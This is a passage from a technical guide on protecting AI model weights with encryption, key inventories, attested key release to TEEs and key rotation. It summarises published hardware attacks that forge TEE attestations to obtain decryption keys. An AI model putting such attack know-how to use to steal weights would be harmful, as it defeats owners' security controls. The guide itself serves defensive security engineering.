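A valid tag proves that a chunk is intact, but not that it is in the right place. Suppose the file stores each chunk with its nonce and tag, and an attacker without the key can write to the storage bucket. If the attacker swaps chunks 7 and 8, both still decrypt without an error, and the server loads a model with two blocks of weights in the wrong positions. The attacker could also cut off the end of the file. If two versions of a model shared a DEK, the attacker could mix chunks from the old version into the new one.

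GCM prevents this with additional authenticated data, which the tag covers but GCM does not encrypt. For each chunk, the developer should include the model's name and version, the format (such as 16-bit or 4-bit), the chunk's number and the total number of chunks. When the server decrypts chunk 7, it supplies the details it expects for that chunk, and decryption fails with an error if it has been given a different one.

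The server must get the expected model name and version from a deployment record that an attacker can't edit, not from the file itself. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the entire file, including its header and wrapped DEK, with an older model from the same developer, and every tag would still match. Even with this check, matching tags show only that someone with the DEK encrypted the file, so proving who produced the model requires a digital signature.

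TESSERA (Naskar) binds weights to their position without a tag by deriving each counter from the memory address, so ciphertext that an attacker has moved decrypts to garbage. However, counter mode alone raises no error, so the chip would compute with the garbage. GCM is the better option for a file in storage, where there is time to check a tag.

### Wrapping the DEK, testing the result and removing the plaintext

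If the KMS supplied a wrapped DEK at the start, the developer only has to store it with the encrypted file. Otherwise, the developer now wraps the DEK with a method that detects tampering, such as the AES Key Wrap algorithm in NIST SP 800-38F. Some KMSs also accept additional authenticated data when they wrap a key. The developer can use this data to tie the wrapped DEK to the same model name and version as the chunks, so that unwrapping fails if either is different.

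The test should follow the same steps as a production server. A different machine fetches the encrypted file and the wrapped DEK from storage, has the KMS unwrap the DEK, and decrypts every chunk. Testing on the original server with the DEK still in memory proves much less, because it would succeed even if the wrapped DEK were corrupt or belonged to another file. The developer should also compare a hash of the decrypted file with a hash of the original, since tags can't detect faults that occurred before encryption, such as a program reading only half the file. At 10 GB per second, a 14 TB checkpoint takes about 23 minutes to test. Testing all 500 takes about eight days, which is manageable because training produces them over months.

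The developer should delete the plaintext only after a successful test. Copies may also be in temporary files, the training machines' local disks, storage snapshots, and the swap space where an operating system puts data that doesn't fit in memory. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them. It is safer to encrypt each checkpoint in memory as the training software saves it, so that no plaintext reaches a disk, and to keep the original in memory until the test is complete. The encrypting server should also erase its copy of the DEK, and the DEK should not appear in any log.

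### Building a secret into the weights

Some researchers have tried to protect the weights themselves, so that even an unencrypted file is useless or harder to sabotage. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AdaLoc, which ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights and removes the top 5%. The missing weights and their positions form the "key" that restores the model. The paper distinguishes this from a cryptographic key. Without it, an image classifier's accuracy on 100 categories fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, about the level of random guessing.

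AdaLoc's main advantage is that the developer can update the model by fine-tuning only the removed weights and sending authorised users the new values, while the other 95% of the network stays the same. In one test, after Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier to a new set of images, unauthorised users got 76% to 87% accuracy with three earlier locking methods, compared with 1% with AdaLoc. Fine-tuning only the removed weights sometimes makes the model worse for authorised users. On a test of sentiment in tweets, one language model scored 66.2%, compared with 74.5% when all its weights were fine-tuned.

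Updating the secret this way requires training part of the network, and it doesn't revoke the old secret, so anyone with the old values and the locked file can still run the old model. The developer could instead remove different neurons, which takes no training but means replacing every locked file. An attacker who kept the old file could then combine it with the new one, and only the neurons missing from both would remain secret. A new DEK doesn't have this weakness. The secret is also inconveniently large, since 5% of the weights in the 2 TB model would be about 100 GB, and the developer would have to encrypt those too.

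Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the locked file and can fine-tune it but has only limited suitable data, though a rival AI developer might have plenty. They also leave out attacks that break the TEE or extract the key from it. Once an authorised machine has restored the weights, AdaLoc does not stop someone copying the complete model.

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes PARDEF, a defence meant to stop sabotage rather than theft. An attacker who can edit a stored model may ruin it by changing a few sensitive weights. PARDEF makes those weights harder to find by secretly reordering and rescaling the channels (the parallel outputs) of each layer. It turns a layer's weights W into P W Q⁻¹, where P and Q hold the secret changes, and adjusts the neighbouring layers so that the changes cancel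 out. It also stores the weights with an error-correcting code and averages several slightly noisy runs of the model. In tests on a small image classifier, an attack that flips selected bits succeeded 82% of the time without PARDEF and 40% to 48% of the time with it, depending on how far the attacker had adapted to the defence.

The reordering and rescaling don't change what the model computes, so a thief can run the file without knowing the secret. The developer can also replace the secret without retraining, by applying new random changes to the original weights and redeploying the file. Duan and colleagues don't claim cryptographic secrecy. Their threat model excludes changes to weights already loaded into memory, attacks on the TEE that holds the secret, and attackers who have the original model. The last exclusion could matter for a model fine-tuned from a public one, since the public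 weights might help an attacker work out the reordering. Unlike GCM, PARDEF can repair some damage, but it lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points. A developer who already uses GCM can detect any altered chunk by its tag and load a clean copy, with no loss of accuracy.

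## Keeping an inventory of keys and model copies

Once the developer in the worked example has encrypted its files, it has 502 DEKs, one or more KEKs and 505 copies of model files. Several teams create and move these files, and the training software saves new checkpoints automatically. An inventory records which key decrypts which file and where each file is. Without one, the developer can't tell which files a thief could read with a stolen key, or which files would become unreadable if an administrator deleted an old key.

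### What SP 800-57 requires

NIST added inventory management to SP 800-57 Part 1 in Revision 5, which requires organisations to inventory all their long-term keys, including the symmetric keys that protect stored data. A data encryption key used to decrypt a model for two years is long-term, unlike a TLS session key, which lasts for one connection.

The inventory must not contain the secret keys, only a reference to each one, such as an identifier or a pointer to its location. The exception is an inventory that also serves as the keys' backup or archive, which needs the same protection as the keys. For each key, the inventory "should" give the owner and anyone who shares it, the type, algorithm and length, the use, and the expiry date, but this is only a recommendation, so a developer could conform with a much less detailed record. A single expiry date is also ambiguous for a DEK, because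 its originator-usage and recipient-usage periods can end years apart, so recording both dates is better.

Revision 5 also requires organisations to record every certificate when they create it, and Barker and Barker keep this rule in the Revision 6 draft. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to its owner, and inference servers typically use certificates to connect securely to the KMS. If a certificate expires unnoticed, new servers can't fetch the DEK and the model may go offline, even though every key is intact.

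### What a model owner needs to add

Most of these fields describe the key and say little about what it protects. Revision 5 does recommend indicating the data on which a key is used, but the Revision 6 draft drops that sentence. The draft still notes that, after a compromise, it is very useful to know what data and other keys the compromised key protected. A model owner should follow the older recommendation and record:

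- which files each key opens, and every location of those files
- which file each copy was made from
- which keys wrap which
- who may request decryption
- which workloads (programs or jobs with their own identity) have already received the key

The last two are easy to confuse. Removing a server's permission stops its next request, but the server may still have the DEK from an earlier one.

Derived copies are the hardest to track, because a quantised file may contain no trace of the model it came from. The program that makes the copy should therefore write the inventory record. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, proposes using digital signatures to verify where a model came from. A quantisation program could sign a statement containing the hashes of the file it read and the file it wrote.

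Some of this information may already be in a model registry, the database in which a developer keeps track of its models and their versions. The main checklist for registries is OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a set of 191 testable requirements from a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. It has three levels, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. The April 2026 text of its chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* has four requirements that bear on the inventory:

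| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A registry lists all deployed model files and produces a machine-readable bill of materials |
| 2 | Safety test results for a compressed model are separate records, linked to that copy's version or hash |
| 3 | A dependency graph identifies every service that uses a model |
| 3 | Fine-tuning pipelines with several stages register their intermediate checkpoints as distinct files |

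A developer at Level 2 could therefore leave all 500 training checkpoints out of its registry, because nobody has deployed them. RAND's guide to securing AI systems has a similar gap, since it recommends a central inventory of "production" models. The EU Code's registry is broader and covers every device and location that stores parameters. The AISVS chapter doesn't require the registry to record which key decrypts each file, so the developer has to add that information itself.

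Recent government guidance on cryptographic inventories aims instead to find algorithms that a quantum computer could break. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told US federal agencies to keep their inventories continuously updated and to use automated tools where possible, because manual methods are "often insufficient". The tools analyse program code and network traffic and supply data for a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a list of the cryptography a system uses. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives the US cybersecurity agency CISA until 19 March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of a CBOM.

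A scan of this kind would show that the developer's software uses AES-256 in GCM mode. This information is useful when an algorithm weakens, but it is the same for all 502 DEKs, so it can't show which file each key decrypts.

CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials, has a record type for keys. The example in CycloneDX's *Cryptographic Key* lists a key's identifier, type, state, size and algorithm, and whether software, an HSM or a TPM protects it. AISVS names CycloneDX as a suitable format for model bills of materials, and OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026) covers that use. A developer could keep key and model records in this one format and link them by key identifier.

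### A filled-in inventory

Suppose the developer uses KEK-1 for the models in service and KEK-2 for the checkpoints. The full model is the last checkpoint without the optimiser's data, and the 4-bit model is a quantised copy of the full model. All the keys are symmetric 256-bit AES keys. These are six of the 504:

| Key | Owner | Use | Stops encrypting | Stops decrypting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
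| KEK-1 | Security team | Wraps DEK-001 and DEK-002 | March 2027 | March 2029 |
| KEK-2 | Security team | Wraps DEK-003 to DEK-502 | March 2026 | March 2029 |
| DEK-001 | Inference team | Full model | March 2026 | March 2028 |
| DEK-002 | Customer team | 4-bit model | April 2026 | April 2027 |
| DEK-003 | Training team | First checkpoint | September 2025 | March 2029 |
| DEK-502 | Training team | Last checkpoint | March 2026 | March 2029 |

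The dates allow a simple automatic check that no KEK stops decrypting before the DEKs it wraps do, unless the developer first wraps those DEKs under another KEK.

The KEKs never leave the HSM, so only the DEKs need the remaining fields:

| Key | Made from | Locations of the file | May request decryption | Has received the DEK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEK-001 | Last checkpoint | Buckets in four regions | Inference services, quantisation job | Export, test and quantisation jobs; 200 inference servers |
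| DEK-002 | Full model | Customer's site | Customer's server | Quantisation and test jobs; customer's server |
| DEK-003 | Training run | Training archive | Training jobs | Training and test jobs |
| DEK-502 | Training run | Training archive | Training and export jobs | Training, test and export jobs |

When a key leaks, the developer traces which DEKs it wraps, which files those DEKs decrypt and where those files are stored. The developer must then work out what a thief could make from the files. When a key is lost, the developer traces the same links to find which files can no longer be read, then checks whether another readable file could replace each one.

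| Key | If the key leaks | If every copy of the key is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KEK-1 | The model in both formats | All five copies in service, but the developer can rebuild them from the last checkpoint |
| KEK-2 | All 500 checkpoints, and therefore the finished model | All 7 PB of checkpoints; the model still runs, but training can't resume from any saved point |
| DEK-001 | The full model, and any smaller copy a thief makes from it | Four copies, which the developer can rebuild from the last checkpoint |
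| DEK-002 | The 4-bit model | One copy, which the developer can make again from the full model |
| DEK-003 | An early, half-trained model | One checkpoint, permanently |
| DEK-502 | The finished model and the data needed to train it further | The last checkpoint; training would have to resume from the one before |

An incomplete inventory would be most misleading about DEK-502. A leak of this key would be worse than a leak of DEK-001, but without the "made from" column, an investigator could easily treat it as a minor incident because the key opens one file in an archive that customers never use.

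The risk from a stolen DEK also depends on where the encrypted model copy is stored. A thief who has DEK-003 still needs to get into the training archive, whereas the customer's staff already have the file that DEK-002 decrypts. If an intruder gains permission to use a KEK without extracting it, the worst case is the same as if the KEK had leaked, but the KMS log may show that the intruder unwrapped only a few DEKs.

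The inventory would also help a thief, because it shows where the most valuable files are and which workloads can decrypt them. The developer should restrict who can read it and, even more tightly, who can edit it.

### Finding keys and copies that nobody recorded

An inventory lists only the keys and model copies that someone entered. To find any others, the developer compares the inventory with records that other systems produce independently, a process called reconciliation.

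The KMS can list its KEKs, and comparing that list with the inventory shows whether any are missing from the inventory. It often can't list the DEKs, because many KMSs generate a DEK, return it and keep no copy. The developer has to find those by listing the files in every storage account, backup and snapshot and reading the key reference in each header. A hash of each encrypted file shows whether it is a copy of one already in the inventory. Every file in storage should then have an entry in the model registry, and vice versa.

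The KMS log shows which workloads requested that a DEK be unwrapped. But with 500 DEKs under KEK-2, an entry may show only that a job used KEK-2, without identifying the checkpoint. If the developer tied each wrapped DEK to a model name and version, and the KMS logs those details, the entry also identifies the checkpoint.

Suppose the developer scans its storage and its servers' local disks. There are 505 recorded copies, one of them at the customer's site, so the developer expects to find 504 large model files. It finds 507. One of the extra files is in the evaluation team's bucket and has the same hash as the encrypted last checkpoint. Someone probably copied it for a test. The developer either deletes the file or records its location.

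The second is on an inference server's disk and has an ordinary Safetensors header with no wrapped DEK. It is a plaintext cache that a program wrote so the server could restart faster. Anyone who takes that disk has the model, whatever happens to DEK-001. The developer should delete the file, fix the setting that created it and check every server with the same configuration.

No recorded key opens the third file, which is about 0.5 TB. A team may have encrypted a new 4-bit copy and forgotten to record the DEK, in which case the developer needs to find that key before someone deletes it. Or a thief preparing to smuggle out a model might have encrypted it with their own key to hide it from scanners that look for weights. The developer should treat the file as a possible theft until someone can explain it.

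The same check finds any KEK with no owner. Such a key is risky because nobody is watching for misuse and an administrator may delete it during a cleanup. A key that hasn't been used recently may still be needed, since an archived checkpoint can go unread for years. The developer should first assign an owner, then search storage for DEKs that the KEK wraps before deciding whether to keep it. Naming a team as the owner, with a current contact, prevents many of these cases because people leave more often than teams disband.

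Decryption calls in the log may also come from a workload that isn't in the inventory. This could be a new service that someone forgot to register, or an intruder using a stolen credential. Failed calls also deserve attention, because a series of refusals for different keys may mean that someone is testing what a credential can open.

Reconciliation can miss some decryptions and some copies. The KMS log records each time the KMS unwraps a DEK, but a server that keeps the DEK in memory can decrypt the file again without calling the KMS. The developer also can't list files on a customer's machines unless the contract allows it, and no listing will include copies on a thief's disk.

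The training software creates checkpoints automatically, so it should also record each one automatically before uploading it. The developer can then run the comparison every day and have people review only the mismatches.

### Accountability and audits

SP 800-57 divides accountability into responsibility and traceability. Responsibility means telling everyone who manages keys what their duties are and holding them to those duties. Traceability means identifying who may generate, use or destroy a key, recording who actually did so, and checking those records. Traceability helps investigators work out when a compromise could have happened and who could have been involved. It may also deter insiders, who know their access is logged.

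Logging attempts to use a key, whether they succeed or fail, is only recommended. But both revisions require an organisation to be able to trace any access to a plaintext key to the person, device or program that obtained it. To conform, the developer needs to know which server received each plaintext DEK from the KMS, even if it doesn't log how the server used the key. For access to wrapped keys, traceability is recommended but not required.

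Each inference server needs its own identity in the KMS. If all 200 servers log in under one name, the log can't show which of them an intruder used. The people who can use or administer the keys also shouldn't be able to edit the log. At Level 2, AISVS similarly requires the system to create an unalterable record whenever someone deploys, reconfigures or retires a model, showing who did it, when, and what changed.

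SP 800-57 requires auditing and recommends three kinds of audit. One is a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer follows its policy and takes place before the system starts and periodically afterwards. Among other things, the auditor confirms that the inventory is accurate, that staff understand their roles and that people lose their access when they change jobs.

Another audit reassesses the protective mechanisms themselves in light of new technology and attacks. A developer might pass its compliance audit because every server runs in the TEE its policy requires, then learn from this reassessment that researchers have broken that type of TEE.

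Reviews of what people and programs did should be more frequent. The reviewer reads the logs to check that everyone followed procedure and accessed only the keys they were authorised to use, and looks into anything highly unusual. NIST sets no interval for these reviews. For a model in constant use, software can compare each decryption call with the inventory as it happens, so people only have to review the exceptions and the approvals.

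An auditor should pick files at random from storage and trace each one to its key, owner and approved users, then pick decryption calls from the KMS log and trace each one to a known workload. Sampling from the inventory itself would never reveal a file that is missing from it. If any trace fails, the developer should find out why before relying on the inventory to determine what a leaked key exposes.

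## Releasing keys to the machines that run the model

The inventory lists which workloads may request each DEK, but the KMS must still verify that a request comes from one of them. A password or access token is weak evidence because anyone who copies one from a server can use it on another machine, and an administrator can use it on the right machine with a modified program that saves the weights. With attested key release, the KMS releases the DEK only to particular software running in a TEE, so a stolen credential is not enough to obtain the key.

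### The exchange between the TEE and the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for this in June 2025. When one of the developer's 200 inference servers starts up, an ordinary program on the server launches the TEE and passes in the encrypted model and its wrapped DEK. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so the same program also relays messages between the TEE and the KMS.

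1. The TEE generates a one-time key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory.
2. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains hashes of the TEE's software and the one-time public key.
3. The TEE opens a TLS connection to the KMS and sends the attestation document and the wrapped DEK.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in its access policy. If they don't match, it refuses the request.
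5. The KMS unwraps the DEK with KEK-1, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE recovers the DEK with its private key and decrypts the model.

The server's administrator controls the program that carries these messages but gains little from that. The administrator can record the KMS's reply but can't decrypt it without the private key in the TEE. Replacing the public key in the attestation document invalidates the hardware's signature. Sending the KMS an old attestation document doesn't help either, because only the TEE that produced it had the private key that decrypts the reply.

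Some systems instead attach the attestation to a TLS connection and trust whatever is at the other end. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. In all seven, an attacker could divert the connection so that a client checked a genuine server but encrypted its data to a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Encrypting the DEK to the attested public key, as in step 5, should defeat a simple relay, but developers of a key-release protocol would still be wise to have specialists verify the exact design.

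The weights also have to reach the GPU. In the most protective arrangement, only the GPU's TEE can obtain the DEK, and the main processor just forwards encrypted data. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the GPU's TEE. The KMS should then require evidence about both TEEs. If the GPU has no TEE, the server can reserve the GPU for the main processor's TEE, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this last approach isn't completely secure.

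The access policy should also exclude TEEs in debug mode, because an operator can inspect their memory. The policy still needs its list of DEKs for each server, because the software in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that works with many models, and the KMS can't determine from its hash which model a server should receive. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone could extract them by taking it apart.

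### Checking the software behind the hash

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. An approved program that can export the weights can still do so after it passes attestation, as Imran Siddique of the security company OPAQUE points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model owner and the service provider therefore both need to read the source code, and the customer may want to as well.

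The finished program can differ from its source, so reading the source isn't enough. An attacker who has compromised the build machine can add code that doesn't appear in the source. Even if the build machine is secure, the provider can't rule out that the owner added code to save customers' inputs, and the owner can't rule out that the provider added code to save the weights.

A reproducible build removes this doubt. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so one party publishes the program and the others build it themselves and compare the files. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into a container and then into a TEE image. If that isn't possible, the parties can use binary analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, though this takes more expertise and may miss something.

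Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. The build tools need checking as well. The white paper cites a 2016 conference talk about build utilities for Intel's SGX TEEs. The utilities were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

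Each new version of the loader has a new hash, and the developer has to remove the old one from the policy. If the developer withdraws a version because of a security flaw but leaves its hash in the policy, an attacker can start that version in a genuine TEE, pass attestation, exploit the flaw and take the DEK. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". While the developer updates its 200 servers one group at a time, the policy has to accept both hashes, so it makes sense to decide before the update begins when to delete the old one.

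### Where the KMS runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS:

| Location of the KMS | Main advantage | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner's account with the cloud provider that hosts the servers | Often has built-in support for attestation | Anyone who takes over the administrator's account, or the provider itself, can decrypt the weights |
| The owner's own machine, outside that cloud | Cloud administrators can't change its policy | Traffic crosses an outside network, and the owner may make mistakes in protecting keys or checking attestations |
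| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | The owner may still make engineering mistakes, and a restart may destroy the key |

The first option is the most convenient, but it enforces attestation only through a condition in the access policy, so an attacker who can edit the policy can defeat it without breaking any TEE. In the white paper's example, an attacker takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, and edits the policy to remove the attestation condition and give the account permission to decrypt.

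The developer should let very few people edit the key-release policy, require a second person to approve each change, and send an alert to someone outside the cloud team whenever the policy changes. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a design for running proprietary models on customers' machines, assigns key release to a separate authority that does not normally administer the servers. Nvidia still lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not stop.

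An owner who runs the KMS on its own machine no longer has to trust the cloud's administrators, although whoever administers that machine can still edit the policy. The owner also has to write or configure the attestation checks. If the KMS failed to verify signatures properly, it would release the DEK to any program whose attestation document listed the right hashes.

RAND's study of weight theft calls for keys to be isolated in a TEE at its two highest security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the KMS may have to keep its keys in encrypted memory and never shut down. A power failure could then make every model file unreadable unless the owner has a backup of the keys, perhaps split among several holders.

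The right choice depends on who controls the inference servers. A developer with its own data centre can run its own KMS there. On rented servers, a cloud KMS is reasonable if the model's owner trusts the provider and mainly fears outsiders. An owner who wants protection from the provider needs one of the other two options. When the 4-bit model runs at the customer's site, the customer must not administer the KMS.

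### Logs and an offline KMS

The KMS should also log the hash of the software that received each DEK. Each legitimate release corresponds to a server loading a model, so the developer can compare the number of releases with the number of loads. If 200 servers each restart once in a week and the log shows 203 releases, the developer has to account for the other three.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. An attacker with a stolen credential would then usually be unable to reach the KMS. In the worked example, this would suit KEK-2, which protects training checkpoints that the developer seldom reads, but it would suit KEK-1 badly. A server that crashed at night couldn't reload its model until someone reconnected the KMS, and a service that adds servers whenever demand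 rises would need the KMS for much of the day. Connecting the KMS automatically avoids the delay, but an attacker who can trigger the connection gets the same access as if it were always online.

### Weights on a customer's hardware

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes growing pressure on AI developers to let customers run valuable models on infrastructure the customers control, including "sovereign clouds" that stay within one country's legal borders. Once the weights are there, the developer has a contract but no technical way to enforce it.

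In September 2026, OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) as a standard for this situation. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for releasing their key, such as the accepted software hashes and the hardware evidence required. The model's owner and a custodian both sign it. The custodian is the organisation that operates the key-release service, which WCM calls the broker.

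The exchange resembles the one that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, but it starts with a challenge, a value that the broker issues for a single use. The TEE must include the challenge in its attestation, which shows that the evidence is new. If the manifest requires a GPU, the evidence must cover the GPU too. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked them, and encrypts the DEK to the TEE's one-time public key. The broker must already know which manifest to apply. Otherwise, a customer could write a more lenient manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it with valid signatures.

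WCM is also meant to let the owner withdraw a key after release. The server must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it fails to, the software in the TEE must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique cautions that a change of status in the Python code doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The software also needs a trusted clock, because a customer who could set it back could postpone the deadline.

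The owner may need to revoke access if the licence expires, the customer breaks its terms, or researchers find a flaw in the customer's type of TEE. Siddique told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer", whereas existing systems protect the customer from the model. But if access is revocable, a customer who builds a business on the model depends on another organisation to keep it running. A broker outage, a billing dispute or the owner's bankruptcy could shut down a model on hardware the customer has paid for.

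The renewal interval determines how much of this risk each side bears. If it is one day, the model stops within a day of the owner withdrawing access, but also stops if the broker is down for more than a day. If it is 30 days, the customer can get through almost any outage, but an owner who discovers misuse may have to wait a month for the model to stop. The contract should therefore set the interval, the grounds for refusing renewal and the notice the customer receives. A custodian independent of both sides would make an arbitrary shutdown less likely.

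OPAQUE has a commercial interest in such arrangements. In June, OPAQUE (2026) announced a platform that runs AI workloads in TEEs, in clouds and on customers' premises. In a release the next month, its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, complained that companies could not run models independently of "the handful of providers currently gatekeeping access to them" (OPAQUE, 2026). WCM lets a company run the model on its own machines, but the owner and the custodian still decide whether it may run.

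The evidence that WCM works comes from OPAQUE itself. According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its development kit produced identical output across 5,948 files.

Anyone can run the public test suite, which has 91 checks at four levels. OPAQUE's reference software passes all of them, but the checks use synthetic certificates instead of real ones from chip manufacturers, and they skip cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test, not independent certification. In Siddique's demonstration, which also used synthetic evidence, the broker released a placeholder key for an approved hash and refused it for a changed one. These tests show that the broker's logic makes the right decisions. A developer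 considering WCM also needs to test it on the hardware the customer will use.

Help Net Security also points out that, even with such a test, a valid signature looks the same whether the attestation key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Researchers have extracted these keys from servers with every security update installed. In *TEE.fail*, an attack first disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device called an interposer on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Server TEEs encrypt their memory, but identical data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repeated ciphertexts to work out an Intel server's attestation key, which let them sign false evidence on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation checks for workloads running without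 TEE protection by presenting evidence from another computer. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

Battering RAM, another interposer attack from 2025, makes several memory addresses refer to the same physical location to extract secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks largely to the same weakness in memory encryption, which only a hardware change can fix.

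In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an interposer can also make a server silently discard data it is writing to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, as if it were new. On Intel servers, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under $200 and that the effect on AMD's TEEs is more limited. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the server.

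Intel and AMD don't claim that their TEEs withstand such attacks. After TEE.fail was disclosed, Intel (2025) repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. Intel does offer a memory-integrity mode on recent processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how the machine is physically protected.

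AMD has responded to at least one software attack with firmware updates. The April 2026 attack, described in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations without touching the machine. A KMS can refuse machines that lack the updates, but that check may not be enough for older chips. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could make the chip appear fully updated.

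If an attacker forges an attestation, the KMS sends them the DEK and logs it as an ordinary release. If the policy accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker doesn't have to enter the developer's data centre. They can buy a server, extract its attestation key and use that key to request the DEK, provided they can reach the KMS and have copied the encrypted model and its wrapped DEK.

The KMS should therefore also check which machine is requesting the key. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the hardware is in a secure location or, more strictly, releasing secrets only to specific processors on a list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine endorse it. If the KMS releases keys only to the processors in the developer's own 200 servers, an attacker has to tamper with one of those servers inside a guarded building.

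A list of approved servers does little at the customer's site, because the customer has physical possession of the approved server. Attestation still stops remote intruders and administrators who use ordinary tools, but it may not stop a customer willing to open the case and spend a few hundred dollars. The developer could put the server in a third party's data centre, or license only a model whose theft it could tolerate. For its two highest security levels, RAND's study calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD say their current products don't provide by themselves.

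### Models on phones and other devices

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues analysed 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% left their models unprotected, so anyone could copy them from the app's files. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps that used some protection, by using simple tools to examine the apps as they ran.

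In 2020, Apple added model encryption to Core ML, its framework for running models in apps. The developer encrypts the model with a key that Apple stores, and the device fetches the key from Apple when the app first loads the model. The file stays encrypted on disk, and the operating system decrypts it in memory. This stops someone from getting the model by copying the app's files, but an attacker with full control of the device may still be able to read it from memory.

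Naskar shows how easy that can be on a device whose main processor and AI accelerator share memory. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar machines, a program with administrator rights recovered every byte of three small models' weights without exploiting any software flaw. TESSERA, Naskar's design from April 2026, would prevent this because the decrypted weights would exist only in the accelerator's own memory. It has three layers of keys:

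- The manufacturer gives each device an RSA key pair and builds the private key into the chip, where only a secure enclave can use it.
- The developer generates a 256-bit AES key for each model. For each device, the developer encrypts this key with the device's public key, together with a hash of the certificate that identifies the app.
- When the app loads the model, the enclave recovers the AES key, checks that the app matches the hash, and puts the key directly into the decryption circuit.

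The first layer does the job of a KEK, so the device needs no KMS when it loads the model. With 2,048-bit RSA, each device's wrapped key takes up 256 bytes, or about 256 MB for a million devices. All the devices can use the same encrypted model file. When the operating system interrupts the accelerator to run another program, the hardware would wipe the key and the decrypted weights. Naskar estimates this would take less than 10 microseconds.

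Nobody has yet built TESSERA in silicon, and its projected speed, 98.4% of the maximum memory bandwidth, comes partly from modelling. Naskar assumes that the attacker can probe the memory chips but can't open the processor or disrupt its operation with electrical faults. This assumption is important because the devices share an AES key, so an attacker who extracted it from one device could decrypt the same model file on all of them. The developer also can't withdraw the key from a device that stays offline. Replacing the key would mean encrypting the model again and sending every device a new file and a new wrapped key, and anyone who kept the old file and key could still use them.

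## Rotating keys and replacing weakened algorithms

Developers change their keys from time to time, a practice called rotation, because a key that stays in use for longer has more chances to leak. A new key helps only against a thief who doesn't yet have both an old model file and its key, since anyone who has kept both can go on using them. Developers also have to replace keys when an algorithm weakens, which became urgent in 2026 for the public-key algorithms used to send keys between machines.

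### How long a key may stay in use

NIST sets separate limits on how long a symmetric key may be used to encrypt (its originator-usage period) and to decrypt (its recipient-usage period). Barker and Barker note that people have historically used "cryptoperiod" for the originator-usage period alone, so a vendor's "one-year cryptoperiod" may put no limit on decryption.

Revision 5 of SP 800-57 gives the same figures for stored data and network traffic. The Revision 6 draft keeps those figures for traffic but gives stored data separate limits that aren't based on time.

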